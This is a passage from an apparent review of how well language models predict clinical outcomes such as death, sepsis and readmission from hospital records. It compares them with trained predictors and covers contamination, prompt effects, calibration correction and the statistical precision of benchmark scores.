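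In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on two sets of intensive-care records. It came fairly close to GRU-D, a neural network from 2018, at predicting death (0.839 against 0.871). It was far behind GRU-D at predicting whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would occur within the next six hours, with an AUROC of 0.722 against 0.897 and an AUPRC of 0.093 against 0.566. On three other datasets, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.71 and 0.80 for predicting death, while the best conventional predictors scored between 0.85 and 0.89. The zero-shot models' probabilities were often badly calibrated.

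Hou and colleagues found that language models predicted readmission about as well as chance. About half of the patients returned within 15 days, and the open-weight models were right for between 44% and 55% of all patients. Claude 3.5 did little better, at 54% and 57%, with a few examples in its prompt. The researchers suggest that records from before discharge contain little information about what happens afterwards. But a language model that another team had fine-tuned for the task was right for 73.9% of the same patients, so the poor results must be partly because the models that weren't fine-tuned failed to use information in the records.

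Combining several models did not improve the ranking of patients by risk in that study. For deaths in MIMIC-IV, gpt-oss-120b alone had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.706 for the team that flagged the most deaths. In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout (2026) also found that single models predicted better than simple teams.

### Why the results disagree

These are the main results side by side:

| Study | Outcome and input | Language model | Trained predictor |
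|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Death, first-day notes | DeepSeek-R1: 0.908 | GatorTron: 0.880 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death, measurements from the whole stay | GPT-5: 0.813 | AdaCare: 0.943 |
| Shin and Kim | Death, first-day codes | Llama-3.3-70B: 0.827 | Code counts: 0.953 |
| Jang and colleagues | Death, intensive-care measurements | GPT-5.1: 0.839 | GRU-D: 0.871 |
| Jang and colleagues | Sepsis, intensive-care measurements | GPT-5.1: 0.722 | GRU-D: 0.897 |
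| Brown and colleagues | Intensive care, arrival data | GPT-4: 0.602 | Boosted trees: 0.894 |
| Shin and Kim | Readmission, codes from the whole stay | Llama-3.3-70B: 0.527 | Code counts: 0.776 |

The language model leads only in the row with notes. Notes are written in the kind of language these models learned from, and they often include the doctor's own opinion of how ill the patient is. A table contains the raw numbers, and the model has to work out what they mean together. This made a large difference to GPT-5's readmission predictions, which scored 0.863 with summaries and 0.657 with measurements.

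Some tables are especially hard for a language model to interpret. Brown and colleagues' Vanderbilt data were largely logs of how staff had used the patient's electronic record. A trained predictor can learn which patterns of use come before a discharge, but a language model can't learn them from medical textbooks. The researchers also entered missing numbers as −1. GPT-4 had to guess what that meant, while the tree-based models could learn it from thousands of examples.

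Accuracy also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Medical writing often describes low blood pressure and failing kidneys as signs of danger, so a model that wasn't trained on a hospital's data can still recognise many patients who are likely to die. Readmission probably depends more on local circumstances, such as how early the hospital sends people home and what care they get at home. A predictor trained on that hospital's patients can learn some of this indirectly.

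Differences between model generations explain part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 0.09 on both of Brown and colleagues' tasks. The later studies used different patients and outcomes, so GPT-5.1's better scores can't be credited to the model alone. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which could trail trained predictors by less.

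The trained predictor used for comparison can also be weak. In the *ClinicRealm* preprint, two tree-based predictors scored 0.712 and 0.646 for death in MIMIC-IV after full training, and GPT-4o easily beat both. Neural networks trained on the same measurements scored above 0.9, which suggests that the trees were a poor fit for the way the researchers had prepared the data. Whether a language model beats "conventional machine learning" may depend on which method the researchers chose and how well they set it up.

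### How much training data changes the answer

Language models can also be trained on patient records, and they often predict risk very well afterward. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) tested Mistral-7B on four MIMIC-IV tasks covering death and readmission. Zero-shot, the model scored between 0.528 and 0.627. After training on patients' histories and then on each task, it scored between 0.775 and 0.932, ahead of every conventional predictor in the study.

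The model's knowledge of language contributed to this result. When the researchers trained the same model with arbitrary codes in place of the names of diagnoses and drugs, its score for predicting death in intensive care was 0.772 instead of 0.887. So the zero-shot model's medical knowledge was useful, but the model needed training on patient data to learn how much weight to give each fact.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *ClinicalBench* (2024), an earlier comparison, found no benefit from it for predicting readmission, whereas Gupta and colleagues' method raised the readmission score from 0.528 to 0.775. With plenty of data, a general language model may also have no advantage over a specialised one. *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* compared fine-tuned models and found that specialised medical-record models led by less than 0.01 in AUROC on groups of more than 30,000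 patients. The best results came from using a language model only to turn each record into a list of numbers, then training a simple predictor on those numbers.

A language model trained on thousands of local patients needs the same data as conventional predictors. The case for zero-shot or few-shot prompting is stronger at a hospital with very few relevant patients. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, studied this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. They put data from 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt, trained conventional predictors on the same patients, and tested all the models on 400 other patients.

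One task was to predict death from sepsis within 30 days, and the other two were diagnostic. With 10 examples, the language models did about as well as conventional predictors with 50. For sepsis, their lead over conventional predictors was statistically significant with 10 and 20 examples. A group of ten sepsis patients could include just one who died, which provides very little information for training a conventional predictor. The language models' earlier training had already linked a high lactate level to a worse outlook.

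To test whether this knowledge was the cause, Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with labels such as "C0" and rescaled the values. The language models then did no better than the conventional predictors. In the main experiment, the choice of example patients also affected the language models' results much less than the conventional predictors'. Both researchers work for a company called TinyPred, so an independent replication would be valuable.

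Zhu and colleagues' experiment with ten patients supports the same pattern on MIMIC-IV, where GPT-4o scored 0.860 for predicting deaths and the best conventional model scored 0.800. On the Tongji data, however, CatBoost trained on ten patients beat all the language models, even though a language model should help with a disease like COVID-19, which was new and had few recorded cases. This is probably because the models used measurements from the whole stay, which made the task so easy that medical knowledge could add little.

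### Whether the models had already seen the patients

As with the public calculator tests, a model's training text may have included these patients' records and outcomes, a problem called contamination. Researchers have to sign an agreement before downloading MIMIC, so its records should not be on the open web, where developers collect much of their training text. But many people have had copies since MIMIC-III came out in 2016, and developers rarely publish a full list of their training data. Contamination is more likely with the Tongji data, which anyone can download from GitHub.

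Contamination can also be indirect. The paper that introduced the Tongji data presented a method for predicting deaths among those patients. A language model trained on this paper could have learned which blood tests mattered most at that hospital, even if its training data included no patient records.

Zhu and colleagues address the risk of contamination with a timeline of the datasets and models. Dates can rule out contamination only if the data appeared after the model's training text ended, and MIMIC-III is years older than DeepSeek-R1. Memorized data may therefore have improved the result for first-day notes, although there is no direct evidence of this.

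Contamination is a poor explanation for the low scores, since it would normally raise them. Brown and colleagues' results also show no obvious benefit from it. GPT-4 did slightly better on Vanderbilt's private records than on MIMIC, though the two tasks were too different for this to be strong evidence. Bigan and Dufour avoided the problem by using three datasets published after the models' training cutoff, so their few-shot results are better evidence of real predictive ability than a similar score on MIMIC would be.

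### What a test on local records adds

A hospital's own unpublished records are unlikely to be in any model's training text, and testing a model on them shows how well it does with the patients it would be used for. Markus and Seinen ran this kind of test on records from Dutch family doctors in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B each patient's age, sex and a list of conditions and drugs from the past year. For dementia within five years, the model scored 0.742, while a standard regression trained on the same records scored 0.841. For heart failure or stroke in people with diabetes, the model scored 0.684 and the regression scored 0.779.

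The language model's probabilities were also less well calibrated, and it tended to repeat the same few values. Both the language model's and the regression's errors differed between men and women, but for dementia the differences were in opposite directions. The overall AUROC alone would not have shown this. For dementia, a score based on age alone would also have been a useful comparison, because the patients were between 55 and 85 and the risk rises steeply over those years.

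Testing on local records can also reveal weaknesses in trained predictors. Shin and Kim applied predictors trained on the Boston records, without retraining, to EHRSHOT, a set of records from Stanford. EHR-BERT's score fell from 0.958 to 0.931 for death and from 0.787 to 0.631 for readmission. A hospital with too few patients to train its own predictor would have to use one trained elsewhere, so the fair comparison there is between a language model and that kind of predictor. The gap could be much smaller than in studies that trained and tested the predictor at the same hospital.

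Privacy rules limit which models a hospital can test. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on only two of their five datasets because the agreements for the others forbid sending records to outside language-model services. Removing personal details first may make a language model's predictions worse. When Brown and colleagues removed all demographic information from the Boston data, the trees still scored 0.894, but the score for GPT-4 with example patients fell from 0.610 to 0.530.

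The best protection against contamination is to record a model's predictions for new patients and then wait for the outcomes, because no training text can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Predictions of death in hospital could be checked within weeks, but predictions of dementia within five years would take five years to check fully, and the model would be long out of date by then.

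## Asking for the prediction and checking its probabilities

Whether the reference answer comes from a calculator or a patient's record, the tester has to decide what kind of prediction to ask for, and this choice limits what they can measure. For the woman with pneumonia, the tester could ask the model to pick one of four answers, or to give a risk group or a percentage. The tester could also ignore the model's wording and read the risk from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

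| What the tester collects | What the tester can measure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of several options | Accuracy | Any service |
| A risk group | Agreement with a reference group, and a rough ranking with many ties | Any service |
| A stated percentage | AUROC, calibration, Brier score, net benefit | Any service |
| The share of repeated answers that predict the outcome | The same, in steps that depend on the number of repeats | Any service, at several times the cost |
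| The model's internal probability of each answer | The same, on a fine scale | Next-word probabilities |

Multiple-choice options are the easiest to mark, but an option such as "1% to 10%" doesn't distinguish a patient at 2% from one at 9%. Risk groups have the same problem, and their names can also be ambiguous. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, point out that patients interpret words such as "rare" and "common" very differently, and often not as officially defined. They suspected that chatbots would copy this everyday usage. A prompt that asks for "low", "intermediate" or "high" should therefore give the percentages for each group. Otherwise a wrong answer may reflect a different definition of the word rather than a different estimate of the patient's risk.

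Every measure in the table can be calculated when a model states the risk as a percentage, but models tend to reuse a few round numbers, and patients given the same number can't be ranked against each other. Jang and colleagues asked two open-weight models to estimate the risk of dying in hospital for each of 3,228 MIMIC-III patients. With reasoning switched off, gpt-oss-120b gave 37% of the patients the same number, and seven numbers covered 75% of them. For Qwen3-14B, seven numbers covered 86.5%.

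The model's internal probabilities give much finer risk estimates. The prompt ends with a question such as "Will she die within 30 days?", and the tester looks up how likely the model is to write "yes" or "no" next. If "yes" has a probability of 6% and "no" 54%, with the rest spread over other words, the predicted risk is 6/(6 + 54), or 10%. On the same patients, this method produced 1,375 different values from gpt-oss-120b. It works with any open-weight model, but often not with a commercial one.

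In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) used this method with a nine-billion-parameter open-weight model that returns probabilities without writing any text. The model runs on a laptop and takes about two seconds per hospital record.

An internal probability, such as the 10% above, describes how the model would continue a piece of text. It may rank patients well and still be far from the frequency of deaths. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for diagnosis in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. They warn against treating a model's probability for its next word as the patient's pre-test probability, which is the chance of having a disease before any test.

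### Stated against internal probabilities

According to Jang and colleagues, Gu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five medical datasets in 2024 and found that the models' stated probabilities separated patients less well than their internal probabilities did. The gap was larger for smaller models and for datasets with a rare outcome.

This advantage can disappear when the model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. When Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write out its reasoning first, the internal probability of its answer, death or survival, was at least 99.98% for every one of the 3,228 patients. Without reasoning, the probability of the more likely answer ranged from 50% to 100%.

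This happened because the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "Therefore, this patient is likely to die" in 71.7% of cases, which left little doubt about the next word. The internal probability then measures how likely the answer is to match the verdict, and it contains almost no information about how close the decision was. Qwen3-14B wrote such verdicts in 44.1% of cases, and its probabilities also moved towards the extremes.

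A tester can recover some of the lost information by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model predicts death. Jang and colleagues show two answers from gpt-oss-120b about the same patient, one listing only signs of decline and predicting death, the other listing only signs of recovery and predicting survival. But counting took around 30 answers per patient to give a better AUPRC than a single stated percentage. Jang and colleagues therefore used stated percentages for models they hadn't trained, including GPT-5.1.

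Internal probabilities make sense for an open-weight model that answers immediately, but a stated percentage is usually the practical choice for a commercial model that reasons first, even though some patients get the same percentage.

### How much the prompt matters

In *ClinicRealm*, the comparison of language models with trained predictors, Zhu and colleagues tried three prompts on tables of measurements. The basic prompt listed the values in sequence. The improved prompt grouped them by measurement and added units, normal ranges and clearer instructions, and the longest also included example cases. In predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.770 with the basic prompt (reported in the preprint), 0.762 with the improved prompt and 0.860 with the examples added. The improved prompt apparently didn't help without the examples. Prompts with example cases are usually called few-shot,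 though Zhu and colleagues call all these results zero-shot.

GPT-5 went the other way on the Tongji COVID-19 patients, where its AUROC for death fell when the improved prompt replaced the basic one. The preprint has results for more models. This table compares the basic prompt with the longest one for predicting death:

| Model | MIMIC-IV, basic | MIMIC-IV, with examples | Tongji, basic | Tongji, with examples |
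|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 0.860 | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.737 | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.856 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.781 | 0.769 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.635 | 0.578 | 0.656 | 0.760 |

On MIMIC-IV, DeepSeek-V3 leads with the basic prompt and GPT-4o leads with the longest, so a comparison using only one prompt could have favored either model.

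Zhu and colleagues suggest that long prompts help small models and can hinder large ones, which already understand the task. The Tongji results mostly fit this, but the MIMIC-IV results look more like the opposite, since the two small models got worse and two of the three large ones improved a lot. The preprint also reports that the same change made all nine language models tested worse at predicting the remaining days in hospital. GPT-4o's average error, for example, grew from 14.6 to 17.9 days. I don't think anyone could have predicted this pattern from the models' sizes.

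Some of GPT-4o's gain may be chance, because only 17 of the 200 MIMIC-IV test patients died. Moving two of those 17 from the bottom of the ranking to the top would produce a gain that large.

The order of the information can matter. When Zhu and colleagues combined measurements with notes, a list of measurements worked best before the note, but if the note came first, the models did better with the measurements written as sentences.

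A tester should choose the prompt using patients outside the test set. Trying three prompts on the test patients and reporting the best score overstates the model's performance, because the best score is partly luck. The more prompts someone tries, the larger the overstatement. A comparison is also unfair if the tester tries ten prompts on one model and only one on another.

### Answers that nobody can read

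Models sometimes reply with an essay, a refusal, or a number in the wrong place, and some reach the length limit before giving a prediction. How the tester handles these replies can change which model scores higher.

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions. Model A gives 100 readable answers, of which 50 are right, and Model B gives 70, of which 42 are right.

| How the tester counts unreadable answers | Model A | Model B |
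|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50% | 60% |
| Counts them as wrong | 50% | 42% |
| Gives them the guessing level, 25% | 50% | 49.5% |

Leaving out unreadable answers measures how accurate model B is when it answers properly. Counting them as wrong is closer to what a doctor using the model would experience, because an unreadable answer is no help. This is the better default for a test of usefulness, but a report should also give the share of unreadable answers so that readers can work out the score under other approaches.

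Zhu and colleagues repaired small formatting errors by hand, such as a missing comma, and recorded missing predictions as 50%. They also dropped some models from the prompting results, including the medical models BioGPT and Meditron, because these largely failed to follow the instructions. The medical models therefore look better as a group than they would if the results included those failures.

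Recording 50% for a failed reply often distorts the results. Only 8.5% of the MIMIC-IV test patients died, so a sensible model should give most of them a low risk, and a patient recorded at 50% would rank above most of the others. If that patient survived, this lowers the AUROC. But if replies fail mostly for the sickest patients, perhaps because their records are the longest, it could raise the AUROC even though the model made no predictions for them. Recording the overall frequency of the outcome, here 8.5%, would harm calibration less, but the patient's place in the ranking would still be arbitrary.

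Zhu and colleagues found that their improved prompt often greatly reduced missing predictions from Gemma-3-4B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, even when it didn't improve accuracy.

### Scores below guessing

Unreadable answers are also the most likely explanation for some very low scores on MedRisk, the four-option test built from risk calculators. Liu and colleagues report that PMC-LLaMA-13B scored 15.83% on the numerical half, where guessing would score 25%. With over 1,200 questions, a gap of nine percentage points can't plausibly be due to chance. If the model guessed whenever it gave a readable answer, about 63% of its answers were readable, since 63% of 25% is roughly 15.8%.

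Other results support this explanation. PMC-LLaMA scored exactly zero in every category of MedCalc-Bench. Mixtral-8x7B, a general model, scored 18.83% on the numerical half of MedRisk, while the smaller Mistral-7B from the same company scored 24.35%. A lack of knowledge about risk doesn't easily explain why the larger model scored lower. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable, so this explanation remains an inference.

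A readable answer can also score below guessing. Lee and colleagues took every answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so every answer was readable. Pythia-2.8B, an old model not trained to follow instructions, scored close to guessing on their four sets of medical questions (19% to 27%), but only 4.2% when asked to choose among six ways an emergency visit could end, where guessing would score 16.7%. Most of these visits ended with the patient going home or into hospital, so a model that mostly picks one of the rare endings will nearly always be wrong. A score below guessing is a reason to read some of the replies before judging the model's knowledge.

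### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and 10 die. The model has overstated the risk by 20 percentage points, or threefold.

The Brier score reflects the error. Each of the 10 patients who died contributes (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, and each of the 90 survivors contributes 0.3², or 0.09, so the average is 0.13. If the model had given everyone a 10% risk, the average would have been 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error (0.2²).

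Expected calibration error measures the gap directly. The tester sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, finds the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

The error for the 100 patients above is 0.20. If the test also included 100 patients who were correctly given a 5% risk, the error for that group would be zero and the overall error would be 0.10.

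A model that gives every patient the average risk has a calibration error of zero, although its predictions don't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A low error is even easier to get when the outcome is rare. In Lee and colleagues' test of predicting death in hospital, 2.6% of the patients died, so predicting a risk of zero for everyone would give an error of only 0.026. The small model Qwen3.5-2B had an error of about 0.02 on this test and an AUROC of 0.711. MedJev ranked patients far better, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its error was 0.286.

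"Calibration error" also refers to two different quantities. On exam questions, it compares the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often it is right. For patients, it compares the predicted risk with how often the outcome occurs. A model can be 90% sure that a patient is at intermediate risk without giving the patient a 90% risk. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* discusses the first quantity and cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. MedJev's calibration error was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of exam-style questions, but this is little evidence of how well its predicted risks would match patients' outcomes.

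### Correcting the probabilities

If a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a tester can correct them without retraining it. The usual method, Platt scaling, has two parameters:

logit(p') = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the model's probability, p' is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down. A value of *b* below 1 makes them less extreme, and a value above 1 makes them more extreme. The tester estimates *a* and *b* with a logistic regression on patients whose outcomes are known, then checks the corrected probabilities on other patients.

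For the patients who were given 30% when the right figure was 10%, logit(0.3) is −0.85 and logit(0.1) is −2.20, so *a* must be −1.35 if *b* stays at 1. The same correction would turn a 60% risk into 28%. Estimating both *a* and *b* requires patients across a range of predicted risks, because one group can't show whether *b* should differ from 1.

As long as *b* is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. It also can't fix a bad ranking or separate patients to whom the model gave the same number.

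The correction can be large. In Lee and colleagues' study, MedJev's predicted risk of death averaged 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died. This difference of 28.6 percentage points equals the model's entire calibration error (0.286), so the model must have overstated the risk at practically every level of predicted risk. A doctor who acts when the predicted risk reaches 10% would have acted on far too many patients.

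| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | AUROC | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.041 |

The abstract links the error of 0.007 to using between 50 and 200 patients with known outcomes, but the detailed results don't support that. With 50 patients, the error for death was about 0.03, which is no better than predicting zero risk for everyone, although MedJev is much more useful for ranking patients. With 200, the errors for the different outcomes ranged from 0.014 to 0.064, so reaching 0.007 must have taken more than 200 patients. This isn't surprising, because a random sample of 50 such patients would contain about one death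 on average, and roughly a quarter of such samples would contain none.

A hospital could use the same patients to train its own predictor instead of recalibrating. For admission predicted two hours after arrival in the emergency department, boosted trees matched MedJev's AUROC with about 100 patients. Matching it for readmission took about 1,000 patients. For death, neither trained predictor matched it with up to 1,000 patients, the most that Lee and colleagues tried. If a hospital has 200 patients with known outcomes, recalibrating seems better for predicting death, and training seems better for predicting admission.

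MedJev's developers adapted it using MIMIC-IV notes, and the test patients also came from MIMIC-IV. Any overlap in patients could have raised its ranking score, because discharge summaries describe how a stay ended. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model on which MedJev is based, still reached 0.899 for death without that adaptation. Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error was even larger than MedJev's, at 0.426, so MedJev isn't the only model whose probabilities need correction.

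The correction also has to match the task. When Lee and colleagues fitted an adjustment to MedJev's confidence on one set of exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A hospital will probably need to fit *a* and *b* separately for each outcome and check them again when its patients or the model change.

### Training a model to give better probabilities

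Recalibration doesn't change a model's reasoning. Jang and colleagues tried to change it, because one-sided arguments and early conclusions had pushed the predicted risks to the extremes. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to weigh the evidence for both survival and death helped a little. When risk was measured as the share of ten answers that predicted death, the model's calibration error fell from 0.236 to 0.205, and its AUROC stayed about the same.

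The TRIAGE method trains a four-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from written examples to argue separately for each outcome and then give its answer without stating a verdict in between, so that its internal probability stays graded. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and gets a higher reward when it assigns higher risks to patients who had the outcome than to those who didn't. Training on the known outcomes also directly adjusts the probability of the final answer.

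Across five sets of hospital records, four for predicting death and one for predicting sepsis, the average calibration error fell from 0.180 after the first stage to 0.038 after the second, and the average Brier score fell from 0.138 to 0.077. Ranking improved much less, with the average AUROC rising from about 0.868 to 0.873. The second stage therefore mostly improved the scale of the probabilities, which Platt scaling also corrects. Part of the initial error may have come from the training, because Jang and colleagues deliberately included extra examples of patients with the outcome, which tends to raise predicted risks.

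Uncorrected probabilities can be less accurate than giving every patient the same risk, as the sepsis results show. About 4% of the patients developed sepsis within the next six hours, so predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.039 (lower is better). GPT-5.1's stated percentages scored 0.084, and gpt-oss-120b's scored 0.187. TRIAGE scored 0.035, only slightly better than the uniform prediction.

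## How far to trust a reported accuracy: repeated runs and number of cases

GPT-4o answered 50.68% of MedRisk's qualitative questions correctly when Liu and colleagues tested it. A second test could give a different figure because GPT-4o might change some of its answers to the same questions (run-to-run variance), or because the new test might contain different questions that happen to be easier or harder (sampling error). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. Run-to-run variance doesn't measure sampling error, so a score can be imprecise even when repeated runs give similar results.

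### How the number of cases limits precision

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions of that kind. If a model would get a share *p* of them right, and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and *p*. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, and the score falls within that distance of *p* in about 95% of tests.

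MedRisk's overall percentages all fit a test set of 1,232 questions in each half. The best score without tools on the quantitative half, 58.77% for OpenAI's o1, corresponds to 724 right answers. For a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,232), or 1.42 percentage points, so the margin is ±2.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions:

| Test questions | 95% margin for a score near 50% |
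|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 1,232 | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

MedRisk's questions aren't fully independent, because each half of the test set has about three questions per calculator. A model that doesn't know a formula will probably get all three wrong. If a model always got each calculator's questions either all right or all wrong, the test would have only 387 independent items and the margin would be ±5.0 points. For estimating how a model would do on other calculators, the right margin is probably between ±2.8 and ±5.0 points.

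The same formula works for sensitivity, but *n* is then the number of patients who had the outcome. In Zhu and colleagues' test on first-day notes, 20 of the 200 patients died, so a sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of about ±20 points. AUROC needs a different formula, and the usual approximation gives DeepSeek-R1's 0.9075 on the same 200 patients a margin of about ±0.09. GatorTron's 0.8797 is well within that margin.

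### What repeated runs add

Suppose a model has some probability of getting each question right, close to 1 for questions it knows and lower for those it wavers on. If a tester runs the test *R* times and averages the scores, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(B + W/R)/n

*B* is the variance of those probabilities between questions. *W* is the variance of a single answer, averaged over the questions, and it is zero for a model that gives the same answers on every run. *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so a single run has the standard error given earlier. More runs reduce only the part of that error that comes from *W*.

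Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times. The spread of its scores (their standard deviation) was 0.20 points on the qualitative half and 0.79 on the quantitative half. Those spreads give these margins:

| Test of GPT-4o | Margin, qualitative half | Margin, quantitative half |
|---|---|---|
| One run | ±2.8 | ±2.7 |
| Average of five runs | ±2.8 | ±2.3 |
| Average of unlimited runs | ±2.8 | ±2.2 |
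| One run on twice as many questions | ±2.0 | ±1.9 |

Doubling the number of questions would help more than even an unlimited number of runs. The spread of 0.20 is also uncertain because it comes from only five runs. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57, though the margins would barely change within that range.

The team ran only two other systems five times: OpenAI's o3-mini and the team's own RiskAgent, which lets a model use risk calculators. The temperature for these runs was 0.6. The team reports no figure for run-to-run variation for the other models on MedRisk, including o1.

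A common mistake is to treat every repeated answer as a new question. Five runs of 1,232 questions produce 6,160 answers, and using 6,160 in the formula gives a margin of ±1.2 points, less than half the correct one. According to the documentation for the software library *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as those that don't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small.

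*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging repeated answers to reduce variance, and advises against changing the temperature for that purpose. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it would probably get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. *W* falls, but *B* rises by the same amount if the accuracy stays the same. The standard error of a single run therefore doesn't change, but repeated runs can no longer reveal the uncertainty that moved from *W* to *B*.

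### Comparing two models on the same questions

Liu and colleagues report that RiskAgent beat the best language models with p < 0.01 in t-tests. The tests presumably compared scores across the five runs. Such a test compares the gap between two models' average scores with the spread of each model's scores across runs, so even a small gap can look very convincing when those scores vary little.

On the qualitative half, o3-mini averaged 52.55% with a spread of 0.60, 1.87 points ahead of GPT-4o. A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is good evidence that o3-mini does better on these 1,232 questions. The t-test doesn't address whether it would do better on another 1,232. For that comparison, the gap has a margin of ±3.9 points if the sampling errors of the two scores are treated as independent.

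In the extreme case, if each of two models repeated its own answers exactly on every run, both spreads would be zero, and a t-test would make a lead of one question in 1,232 look certain.

RiskAgent scored 22 points higher than o1 on the qualitative half, a gap too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

When two models answer the same questions, a tester can do better than treating their scores as independent. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which model is better. If *b* is the number that only model A gets right and *c* the number that only model B gets right, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

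√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

On the qualitative half, o1 answered 693 questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 answered 668, a difference of 2.0 points. Many combinations of *b* and *c* would produce this result:

| Only o1 right | Only GPT-4.5 right | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 2.0 points | ±1.3 |
| 125 | 100 | 2.0 points | ±2.4 |
| 317 | 292 | 2.0 points | ±3.9 |

The bottom row is roughly what would happen if the two models' successes were unrelated. The difference is clearly larger than its margin only in the top row. A reader can't tell from the two accuracies alone which row is closest to the truth, so a comparison should also report *b* and *c*. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired answers, uses only these two numbers.

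Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, where two models answer the same questions, than for a single model's score. A hard question is usually hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. The remaining variation is largely from differences in each model's answers from run to run, which averaging can reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that the error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, is about 4 points, and that averaging reduces it to 1 or 2.

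### A spread that is hard to explain

One of MedRisk's run-to-run spreads looks oddly large. On the 259 cardiac questions in the quantitative half, o3-mini averaged 61.70% with a spread of 4.64 points. If its answers varied independently from question to question, the expected spread would be at most about 3.1 points, and it would be that large only if the model had a 50% chance of getting each question right. It should be smaller if the model consistently answers some questions correctly.

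Five runs are too few to tell whether this spread is due to chance. Even with 259 toss-ups, a spread of 4.64 or more would occur in about one in 20 sets of five runs, and this is the largest of the many spreads that Liu and colleagues report. A single bad run could also explain it. The spread would be 4.64 if four runs had the same score and the fifth differed by about 10 points, which could happen if something went wrong with about 27 replies. The figure may also be a misprint.

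A spread of 4.64 on the cardiac questions would move o3-mini's score on the whole quantitative half by about 1 point, which is nearly all of its overall spread of 1.02. Whatever caused the spread therefore seems to have affected mainly the cardiac questions. Liu and colleagues single out cardiac risk as an area where RiskAgent is steadier than o3-mini, but the 4.64 spread is weak support for that.

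Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) found something similar with more runs. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, they put each question to a set of open-weight models ten times. On a general-knowledge test at a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral-8x7B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten for 99% of the questions, yet its accuracy had a spread of 9.3 points across runs. One faulty run that scored about 30 points below the others would produce both results.

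The model's answers to individual questions would help to settle such cases. A tester can use them to estimate how often the model changes its answer between runs, and how much its accuracy should vary as a result. If accuracy varies much more than that, something affected the answers across a whole run.

### Stable averages and unstable patients

Even when the spread is small, a model may give the same patient different answers in different runs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3-8B-instruct averaged 55.9% over ten runs on the 1,273 exam questions in MedQA's test set, with a spread of only 0.7 points. But it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs to only 70% of the questions. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out in the overall score, but they can't cancel out for a patient who gets only one answer. If the model had a 50% chance of answering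 each of the other 30% of the questions correctly, the expected spread would be √(0.3 × 0.25/1,273), or 0.77 points, which is close to what Pinhanez and colleagues found.

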